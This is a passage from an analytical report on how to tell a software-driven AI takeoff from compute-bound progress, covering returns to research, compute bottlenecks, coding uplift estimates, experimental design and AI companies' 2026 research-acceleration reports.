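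This is a fair defence of the predicted trend, but the low level still matters. AI that makes researchers 35 per cent faster contributes much less to a feedback loop than AI that makes them 60 per cent faster. The estimates are also very uncertain, and the AI Futures Project team said in replies to readers that they wished they had better ones.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the overall score had risen by August. They put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent, with uplift still far behind most other categories. However, they had also dropped older predictions about benchmarks and compute and split uplift into two measures, so some of the increase may come from the change in questions.

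A larger problem is that scoring progress this way means treating any shortfall as a delay. AI Futures Project calculated that at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or somewhat later if growth in compute and staff slowed. But a shortfall could also mean that the takeoff will never happen. To tell which, someone would have to grade a compute-bound scenario against the same data. That scenario would probably have done well on most of the list for 2025, because *AI 2027* doesn't depict a dramatic acceleration until 2027.

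### Explaining contrary evidence away

At the CSET workshop, participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation would affect research. Toner and colleagues describe four models:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. Researchers get past bottlenecks quickly, and productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold.
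- **Fizzle:** AI also does a growing share of the research, but the results are too small to keep the process going. Capabilities level off fairly early.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI automates some activities, such as coding, but not others, such as planning a research programme. The slow parts then limit the whole.
- **Expanding pie:** as AI takes over existing tasks, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only humans can do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central.

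Amdahl's law, from computer science, implies that if AI speeds up 80 per cent of the work a hundredfold and the other 20 per cent not at all, the whole process speeds up less than fivefold. The slow part could be waiting for chips, in which case this model describes compute-bound progress, or it could be human judgment, in which case more chips would not help much. In all four models AI does a growing share of the research at first, so growing automation cannot show which one is correct.

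Toner and colleagues report that people in both main camps could explain contrary evidence as temporary. Someone who expects slow progress might point out that AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard. An opponent could answer that the models only need better software tools and will then catch up quickly. Someone who expects fast progress might point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. An opponent could answer that these tasks are unusually easy to define and check, so automating them only means that AI reaches the next obstacle sooner.

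Each of these replies contains a prediction, so the views can still be tested. If poor tools were the problem, AI should soon have become much better at using computers, and OSWorld scores did rise from 24.5 to 72.6 per cent in about a year. A sceptic can still object that OSWorld tests simple tasks in a controlled setting, but should then say which harder tasks will remain difficult, and for how long.

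With such deadlines, even weak evidence can add up. Suppose people who expect fast progress give a particular bottleneck a 30 per cent chance of surviving each year, while their opponents give it 80 per cent. If the bottleneck survives one year, the evidence favours the opponents by 2.7 to 1. After three years the ratio is 19 to 1, if neither side changes its yearly estimate. People who expect fast progress would probably raise theirs after the first year, which would make the later evidence weaker.

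The test may still come too late to be useful. A bottleneck that nobody has seen might not exist, or it might appear only when AI has automated nearly everything else. The blogger at Second Thoughts originally wrote that the predictions of the explosive and more gradual views do not diverge until strong AGI arrives. Eli Lifland of the AI 2027 team objected that this would mean no evidence before then, and the blogger changed the sentence to say that the predictions do not diverge "much". Lifland expects useful evidence to appear earlier but worries that people will not update on it, because perhaps none of it will be obviously decisive.

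Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is harder to test with capability indicators. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that neither a disappointing model such as GPT-5 nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis, because they expect AI to affect society slowly even if its capabilities advance quickly. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They also agree that strong AGI in widespread use within a decade would mean their view had failed. These concessions make the thesis testable, but mostly by events that people would want warning of.

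### The promised metrics

At the end of the Asterisk essay, the two groups said they were working together on metrics to distinguish their scenarios in advance. They do not appear to have published a joint set since. Narayanan and Kapoor have instead helped to start CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks. Its 17 founding researchers have varied expectations about AI but include nobody from the AI 2027 team. Kapoor and colleagues describe the first test, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with two errors, one of which needed human help.

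A later experiment is closer to what the groups promised. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing resources and the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but an accompanying essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describes their poor judgment. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day, dismissed promising ideas because of weak data, and left more than half of one budget unspent.

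Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Still, repeating such tests could show whether human judgment remains the slow part in the Amdahl's law model. If agents began to pass regularly, that version of the model would lose much of its support, and so would an early plateau. Compute-bound progress would not, because a shortage of chips could hold back even AI researchers with excellent judgment.

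## Deriving observables from takeoff and timeline models

An analyst can use a mathematical model of AI progress to choose an indicator, rather than picking a famous one and then arguing about what it means, as people usually do. She finds the parameter whose value differs between her scenarios, simulates progress under each value, and compares the model's predictions for observable quantities. The best candidate is the quantity whose predicted distributions overlap least. She also needs to know when the distributions start to diverge, because earlier readings would barely help her tell the scenarios apart.

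Two parameters best distinguish a takeoff from compute-bound progress. One is the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The other measures how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

### Successive doubling times

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what r implies if AI does all AI research and compute stays fixed. In their toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double software efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. Progress slows down if the next doubling takes six papers, because the pair need three months to write them, and speeds up if it takes three papers, because they need only a month and a half.

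The general result takes four steps:

1. By the definition of r, one doubling of efficiency requires 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, which multiplies that effort by 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who do the work twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

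The model's indicator is the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. This ratio is 0.71 when r = 2, 1 when r = 1, and 1.35 when r = 0.7.

The speed of progress is a much worse indicator. Eth and Davidson consider a first doubling that takes one month. With r = 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, yet software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Many observers would call that a takeoff, even though the feedback loop would already be fading. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. That jump would happen whether r was above or below 1.

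To find the parting date, suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes six months, and that an analyst can measure the number of doublings with a standard error of one. (These numbers are invented.)

| Months since automation | Doublings if r = 2 | Doublings if r = 0.7 | Average weight of evidence, in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 6 |
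| 18 | 6.1 | 2.4 | 30 |

The reading provides almost no evidence for the first year, but overwhelming evidence by month 18. With r = 2, however, software improvement in the formula grows without limit by month 20 or 21, so this evidence arrives less than three months before the model breaks down. Measuring more precisely would give more warning than waiting for later readings. If the standard error were a quarter of a doubling, the reading at month 12 would already provide 21 decibans of evidence.

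### How fast the signal appears

The simple formula assumes that r stays constant, that training a new system takes no time, and that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work. The last assumption is doubtful, because researchers duplicate each other's efforts and compete for compute. Forethought therefore uses a more general formula:

length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

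Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the number of parallel researchers suddenly doubles. Forethought's median estimate of p is 0.3. With that value, the ratio is 0.90 for r = 2 and 1.09 for r = 0.7, both close enough to 1 for noise to hide the difference. In the example above, the reading at month 18 would provide less than 1 deciban of evidence instead of 30, and the evidence would not reach 29 decibans until month 36.

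The value of p is at least as uncertain as that of r. Chan and colleagues average historical estimates that imply an r of about 1.4 and a p of 1.4, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. With the same r and Forethought's p, it would take 94 per cent as long. An analyst who measured the ratio of successive doubling times could therefore tell whether r was above or below 1, but not by how much.

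Even that conclusion would be temporary, since r must fall as software approaches its physical limits. In Forethought's median simulation, r starts at 1.2, and progress speeds up at first but begins to slow after training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten. Longer doubling times late in the process would therefore not rule out an earlier takeoff.

### How growing compute hides the signal

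Companies would probably keep adding chips after automating research, which can make a weak feedback loop look like a strong one. Suppose r is 0.7 and the number of chips running AI researchers doubles every year. In the simple model, software efficiency eventually grows r ÷ (1 − r), or 2.3, times as fast as compute, doubling every 5.1 months. If it was doubling every eight months when AI took over the research, observers would see its doubling time shorten for a while, just as in a takeoff.

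Plotting software efficiency against cumulative research effort instead of time partly solves this problem. With r = 0.7, each doubling of efficiency would still take 2.7 times as much effort as the one before, however many chips the companies bought. Counting the effort of AI researchers requires data on how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect this data.

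This doesn't correct for chips used in experiments and training, which can themselves cause software progress. In addition, some methods help only at large scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an analysis that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and attributes all but a factor of about 2.6 to changes whose benefits depend on scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find far fewer such improvements, and r would then be lower than the historical record suggests.

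### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated research, so researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI published estimates for several fields in 2024, and Ho and Whitfill added more in 2025. The table also includes Forethought's adjusted figure for AI software as a whole and Tadepalli's for the efficiency of running AI models.

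| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2024 estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Image recognition, 2025 estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, 2025 estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer chess, 2024 estimate | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI software as a whole, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

(The ranges cover 90 or 95 per cent of the probability, except for the adjusted figure, where they are the limits that Forethought chose.)

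Only the range for language models excludes 1, and it does so barely. Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence for a takeoff, but the likely biases are as large as the gaps between the estimates and 1. For example, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. Chan and colleagues point out that this can make the estimates too high or too low if neighbouring fields contributed ideas and grew at a different rate.

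Forethought's estimate of 1.2 depends heavily on judgment. It starts from the 1.4 estimated for image recognition, doubles it because better training also makes AI more capable, and raises it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. It then cuts this to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen over time. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps would end at about 0.6, and the model would predict no takeoff.

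Tadepalli models capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. A takeoff requires returns above 1 on both. If capability lags, the people doing the remaining tasks limit progress. If efficiency lags, a nearly fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. The central estimates of these returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this percentage is not the probability of a takeoff, because the inputs are too rough.

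The simulations are more useful for choosing indicators. Tadepalli calculated how much learning each input exactly would reduce the variance in the outcome, which serves a similar purpose to calculating expected information gain. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the variance, and learning all five other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. A takeoff occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

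Learning the growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the variance, partly because METR has already measured that rate fairly precisely. An unexpected change in the rate could therefore still be informative.

Tadepalli's model also gives a threshold for efficiency returns. They exceed 1 if the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance falls more than about 2.4-fold a year, the rate at which the number of research staff at leading companies has grown. One estimate of the fall, based on the prices of openly available models, is 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The threshold will rise as AI does more of the research, because total research effort will then grow faster than staff numbers. The model leaves out experiments, so passing the threshold would not rule out a shortage of chips for running them.

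*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by about 15 per cent. A rough calculation based on the last two years puts the current gain below that.

### When researchers have to share chips

Even a high r may not produce a takeoff if AI researchers run out of compute for experiments. Economists often describe such limits with a *constant elasticity of substitution* function. In the version that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research, compute and labour have equal shares:

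speed of research = (0.5 × compute^ρ + 0.5 × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

All three quantities equal 1 today. The substitution parameter, ρ (rho), is negative if labour can't fully replace compute. If compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and the speed approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 2 when ρ is −1 and 32 when ρ is −0.2. As ρ approaches 0, the ceiling rises without limit and the speed approaches the square root of labour.

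| Research labour, compared with today | Speed if ρ = −1 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit |

Small early speed-ups barely separate these cases. Starting from today's mix, 1 per cent more labour speeds research up by about 0.5 per cent whatever the value of ρ, which affects only how quickly the benefit shrinks as more labour is added. When AI has doubled research labour, the predicted speeds differ by about 6 per cent, and nobody can measure the speed of AI research that precisely. A tenfold increase in labour would separate ρ = −1 from the other two, but separating −0.2 from 0 would take a much larger increase.

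Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that compute would soon stop a software-driven takeoff. They cite, for example, an estimate from US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research. The economic studies cover roughly twofold variation in the ratio of labour to capital, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And when algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments.

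Sceptics can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, which keep growing. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck. But the number of researchers also rose, and if their extra work made up for the missing experiments, that would show that research labour can partly substitute for experiments, but not how much.

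Forethought also considers any ceiling below 10 implausible, based mostly on intuition about what unlimited researchers could do with smaller and better-designed experiments. It settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, so limited compute would not stop a takeoff until its later stages. Even so, it gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

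Whitfill and Wu tried to measure substitution directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies can easily replace researchers with chips, they should have responded by buying many more chips per researcher. The size of the response gives the *elasticity of substitution*, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), and a value above 1 means there is no ceiling.

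They estimated the elasticity in two ways and got opposite answers. It was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they treated compute itself as the input to research, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they treated the number of near-frontier experiments as the input. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would not speed up progress unless they could also run more large experiments.

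The data can't show which version is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no research compute figures for most of these, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

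### Uplift as a clock

If the scenarios separate only after AI has multiplied research labour many times over, it would help to know when that will happen. The AI Futures Project's 2026 model forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading company would value more for coding than all its human software engineers. The project used to base this forecast on time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would have. The project now gives the most weight to coding uplift.

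The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed that AI adds, grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, gives median estimates of 2 for present uplift, five months for the doubling time and 20 for the uplift of an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The full model also accounts for the time needed to train new systems and lets the doubling time shorten as AI automates more tasks.

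The result depends heavily on the estimate of present uplift. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers and changes only the starting point.

| Estimate of present uplift | Source | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 1.7 | Private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for all AI research labour | 24 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Average from a survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 |

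METR thinks its figure is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The growth rate is at least as uncertain. The staff surveys imply that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. Kokotajlo lengthens this doubling time to three and a half months because the newest model was unusually good, and then to five, partly because colleagues think growth has been slower.

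Coding uplift can indicate when to look for evidence that favours a takeoff over compute-bound progress, although rising uplift isn't such evidence itself. If AI sped up all research labour as much as coding, the three values of ρ in the earlier table would imply almost the same pace of research at an uplift of 2, but speeds of 1.9, 3.6 and 4.5 at an uplift of 20. On Kokotajlo's medians, the pace of software progress should therefore become informative about compute bottlenecks in roughly two years, or later if the rest of research speeds up less than coding.

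A dated event in a published scenario is a poorer guide to timing, because it may not come from a model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that *AI 2027* had AI making software progress 1.5 times faster by early 2026. He also says that the timelines and takeoff forecasts published with the scenario mostly explained the team's reasoning, since changing the story's dates to match new calculations would have been too much work. If such an event doesn't happen on time, that is evidence against the story but not necessarily against the model.

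### Designing a measurement to tell models apart

Statisticians studied how to choose between rival models long before anyone modelled AI takeoff. *GPdoemd* (2018), a paper on software for designing experiments, traces the basic rule of measuring next where the models' predictions differ most to Hunter and Reiner (1965). This rule can fail when the largest difference is also the hardest to measure. In *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, Box and Hill (1967) proposed a criterion that accounts for measurement noise and uncertain parameters. Their criterion applies Lindley's expected information gain to the choice between models.

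*Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) notes that the criterion can prefer one experiment even though another is always more likely to lead to the right conclusion. The criterion also only ranks the models against one another, so it may select the least inaccurate of several bad ones. *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches* (2018) describes an alternative that tests whether each model could have produced the data, so every model can fail.

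Takeoff models are differential equations with uncertain parameters. *A robust optimization approach to experimental design for model discrimination* (2011) gives a method for finding experiments that separate such models across the parameter values each might have. Checking only the central values would overstate how well the ratio of doubling times separates the models. A ratio of 0.90 fits r = 2 with p = 0.3 and r = 1.18 with p = 1 equally well. Telling these apart would also require measuring p, for example by suddenly adding researchers to some projects and not to others.

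Outside observers can only choose what to measure and when, but AI companies can run experiments. In the production function above, cutting compute to a tenth separates the values of ρ as well as multiplying labour by ten, because only the ratio of compute to labour matters. A company could therefore estimate ρ by giving some teams a tenth of their usual chips, without waiting for AI to enlarge its workforce. Under the three values of ρ, those teams would work at 18, 28 and 32 per cent of their normal speed. They would have to rely on their own experiments, since results borrowed from better-equipped colleagues would hide the effect of the shortage.

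According to Forethought, AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that such a cut would slow them to 60 per cent of normal speed. None of the three predictions is close to that figure. One explanation is that compute's share in research is much smaller than half, which would also change the ceilings. Adjusting the share to fit the guess raises the ceiling from 2 to about 14 if ρ is −1, and from 32 to about 4,800 if ρ is −0.2. The guess may be wrong, but an estimate of ρ clearly does little to narrow the range of possible ceilings without an estimate of compute's share.

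### When models agree for the same reason

Kokotajlo found it striking that coding uplift, company revenue and time horizons all led to similar dates for an Automated Coder, and became somewhat more confident. The three methods use different data, but each extrapolates a trend in AI capability and puts the result into the same larger model, with parameters chosen by the same few people. If that model gives the wrong forecast of capability growth, all three dates will be wrong. The team acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen parameters that supported their existing views.

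An omission can affect every run of a model in the same way. Until 2026, the AI Futures Project's model left out the time needed to train new systems with improved algorithms, so thousands of simulations with different parameters could not have revealed the mistake. When the team added this delay, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

The estimates of r also overlap, so they are not independent. Eth and Davidson rely on Epoch AI's figure for image recognition, as does Forethought, and Tadepalli's estimate includes the rate of progress in that field. All the estimates use versions of one equation from the economics of innovation, which economists have tested mainly on growth of a few per cent a year.

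Before relying on an indicator, an analyst should check whether it still separates the scenarios in a model built differently. The ratio of doubling times only partly passes this test. If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, doubling times might never shorten even if the historical estimates of r are correct. Longer doubling times could then reflect a shortage of either new ideas or compute, and a larger supply of compute would help only with the second.

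## Measurements that separate software-driven from compute-bound progress

Comparing the pace of software progress with the growth of research compute can help distinguish a software-driven takeoff from compute-bound progress, but outsiders can measure neither well. They also need indirect evidence about whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, posted in January 2026 on the forum LessWrong, ranks possible evidence of both kinds. Its author expects some useful evidence within a year and fairly decisive evidence by 2030.

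### Strong and weak evidence for a takeoff

Progress that keeps accelerating after chip factories approach their limits would be strong evidence for a takeoff, according to the post. An analyst checking for this needs yearly figures for research compute and for the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If research compute keeps growing at the same rate while software efficiency takes less and less time to double, the claim that progress is compute-bound becomes hard to defend. But companies can increase research compute without buying more chips. A company that uses 30 per cent of its chips for research could double that share by serving fewer customers, and chip sales figures would not show the change. Chip supply may also keep growing quickly until well after a takeoff begins, in which case this test would come too late.

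Important discoveries by groups with few chips, such as university laboratories or Chinese companies under export restrictions, would also be strong evidence that good ideas can replace experiments. If they can, these groups should keep finding methods that the leading companies adopt; if not, their contributions should dwindle as the gap in compute widens. The best-known candidate is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. However, as the post acknowledges, leading companies may have found the same methods earlier and kept them secret. Small groups can also benefit from other companies' compute by training on the outputs of their larger models. The post gives only medium weight to companies such as Anthropic using talent to make up for having less compute.

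Another indicator in the post is whether findings from small experiments, such as better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training), still hold in large training runs. A suitable measure would be the share of methods that, having beaten the standard one in a small run, beat it again in a run a thousand times larger. The higher this share, the more ideas AI researchers could test with little compute instead of waiting for big runs. Published results probably overstate the share, because people seldom write papers about methods that failed to scale. An essay by Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

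Large speed-ups from AI coding rank lower. According to the post, once AI has automated coding, progress will probably depend on *research taste*, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Faster growth among start-ups ranks lower still, since a strong economy could also cause it.

A takeoff that has begun could also fade if good ideas run out. The post suggests watching whether inventions as important as the transformer keep arriving at a constant rate, but notes that people may recognise them only in retrospect. Its three past examples date from 2012, 2017 and 2020. At that rate, ten years of watching would give only two or three data points.

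### Whether evidence from before a threshold counts

A commenter objected that most of this evidence is about the wrong thing, because a software-only takeoff needs some mental resource that people can hardly increase but AI systems can, perhaps the ability to learn from very few experiments or to develop theory that would take humans a thousand years. On this view, until AI systems can increase this resource, the returns to ordinary research are little evidence of what will happen afterwards, just as data from before COVID-19 existed were no evidence of how fast it would spread. Each new AI system that fails to start a takeoff shows only that its own abilities were insufficient, and the next one might succeed.

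The author agreed that work late in a takeoff may look nothing like human research, but argued that early on, AIs doing research may resemble a much larger human workforce, especially if people still manage them. If current returns to research are too low for progress to compound, a takeoff is less likely to start. The author also expects partly automated research to provide more relevant evidence soon. The commenter still held that only systems already past the threshold would be informative.

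One calculation can include both positions. Suppose a study finds that extra research labour produces little extra progress. An analyst gives that finding a probability of 0.6 under compute-bound progress and 0.2 in a takeoff that builds up gradually, so the finding favours compute-bound progress by 3 to 1. Suppose she also thinks that half of all takeoffs would begin at a hidden threshold, and that the finding has a probability of 0.6 in those too. The finding's average probability in a takeoff is then 0.4, and the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1. A second, independent study with the same result would favour compute-bound progress by only 1.2 to 1, because threshold takeoffs would by then account for three-quarters of the probability she gave to a takeoff.

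The objection therefore weakens the evidence but doesn't make it worthless, unless the analyst is certain that every takeoff needs a threshold. Anyone who believes in such a threshold should say what ability would cross it. *Sample efficiency*, the ability to learn from few examples, is at least measurable, and Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether it improves as AI research becomes more automated.

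### Why software progress is hard to measure

Almost every test above requires knowing how fast software is improving. An Epoch AI essay collects estimates of the yearly reduction in the compute needed for a fixed capability. The central estimates run from about 3-fold to 20-fold, with error ranges stretching from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The essay's own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold.

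Researchers estimate the rate of software progress in two ways. They can pick a capability level and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Few models have both known training compute and comparable test scores, so the resulting estimate can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, which implies a 244-million-fold improvement per year. Researchers can also fit a statistical model to all the data at once. One such model assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. A critic calculated that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

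Even a correct figure would not show where the progress came from. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a 10-fold yearly gain implies that software became about a million times more efficient between them. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Epoch AI suggests two other explanations, which imply different futures.

Better data is one source of AI progress. Companies have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text, and increasingly with text written by other models. If most progress comes from data, AI researchers might be able to produce more of it without larger training runs, which would make a takeoff more likely. Toner and colleagues describe an employee of a leading company who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made himself. But estimates of the gains from better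 data can leave out the compute used to produce it. DistilBERT, an early small model, kept 97 per cent of its larger teacher model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute, a figure that excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

The other explanation is that some methods help more as training runs grow, which favours compute-bound progress. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the advantage kept growing at that rate, fourfold annual growth in training compute would multiply measured efficiency by about 1.8 each year, even if no one invented a new method. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so applying their results to recent models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

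Raising the estimate of software progress from 3-fold to 10-fold a year roughly doubles the estimated returns to research, which strengthens the case for a takeoff, but attributing much of that progress to growing training runs lowers the estimated returns again. The Epoch AI essay concludes that a software-driven explosion is less likely than it seemed before, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a single year at about 15 per cent.

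A change in the pace of progress may be easier to detect than the pace itself. An estimate that is always three times too high will still show whether the pace has doubled. But this works only if the error stays constant, and it probably hasn't. Companies now do much more training after the main run, for example to improve reasoning, and rarely disclose how much compute that takes. Capability tests that are hard enough for new models are also running out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

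### Experiments that could help

Researchers could separate the effects of data and algorithms by training four models, one for each combination of old or new algorithms with old or new data. If new algorithms alone halved the compute needed and new data alone cut it to a tenth, data would be the larger source of progress. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would show which gains depend on scale. Gains of the same size in small and large runs would be evidence for a takeoff, while gains that appeared only in large runs would be evidence for compute-bound progress. Epoch AI wants experiments on scale that use much more compute than researchers could afford in existing studies, but a direct test at the frontier would cost as much as a frontier training run.

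A company that tries the earlier idea of giving some teams a tenth of their usual chips should choose those teams at random. Companies normally give more chips to their most promising projects, which makes chips look more useful than they are. If output typically varies by a factor of two between similar teams, an experiment with 25 teams in each group would put the predictions for poor substitution (18 per cent of normal speed) and good substitution (32 per cent) almost three standard errors apart. Separating 32 per cent from the intermediate prediction of 28 per cent equally well would take about 440 teams in each group, so an experiment could detect a severe bottleneck but probably not a mild one.

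A trial could also vary both AI labour and compute. Chan and colleagues propose comparing human teams, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If each group also worked once with plenty of chips and once with few, the trial would show whether extra AI labour still helps when chips are scarce. The extra labour should help a lot if a takeoff is possible, and very little if compute is the bottleneck. The results would depend on which tasks are chosen, since clear, self-contained problems suit AI systems better than vague ones.

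Accidents sometimes provide similar evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes what happened after the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons on 7 August. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved other work onto them, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. Other work was evidently waiting for chips, as we would expect in either future. It would be more informative to know how much each project slowed, which the post doesn't report.

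### What the companies published in late 2026

In November, OpenAI's second post titled *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Such rapid automation would also be expected if progress were compute-bound. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the rise could overstate the agents' improvement if staff learned what agents do well, or understate it if they began delegating harder work. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75 per cent of the time on complex code for running finished models.

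OpenAI's other figures have the same weakness. By mid-August its research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one day before June. The median researcher's use of agents, at list prices, rose from about $600 a day in August to $2,400 in October, a rate of about $600,000 over a working year. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. The increase could have come from agents, compute or both.

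Google DeepMind's results favour compute-bound progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Argon itself scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. These results are only moderate evidence, because the first stage of a takeoff could look much the same while people still did so much of the work.

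Six weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because the article defines the term broadly enough to include AI that helps scientists write and debug code. Without a new value for the index, the remark adds little.

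Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) is more informative. In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Public estimates of their compute were typically too high. If outsiders overestimated a model's compute by a factor of three, they underestimated its software efficiency by the same factor.

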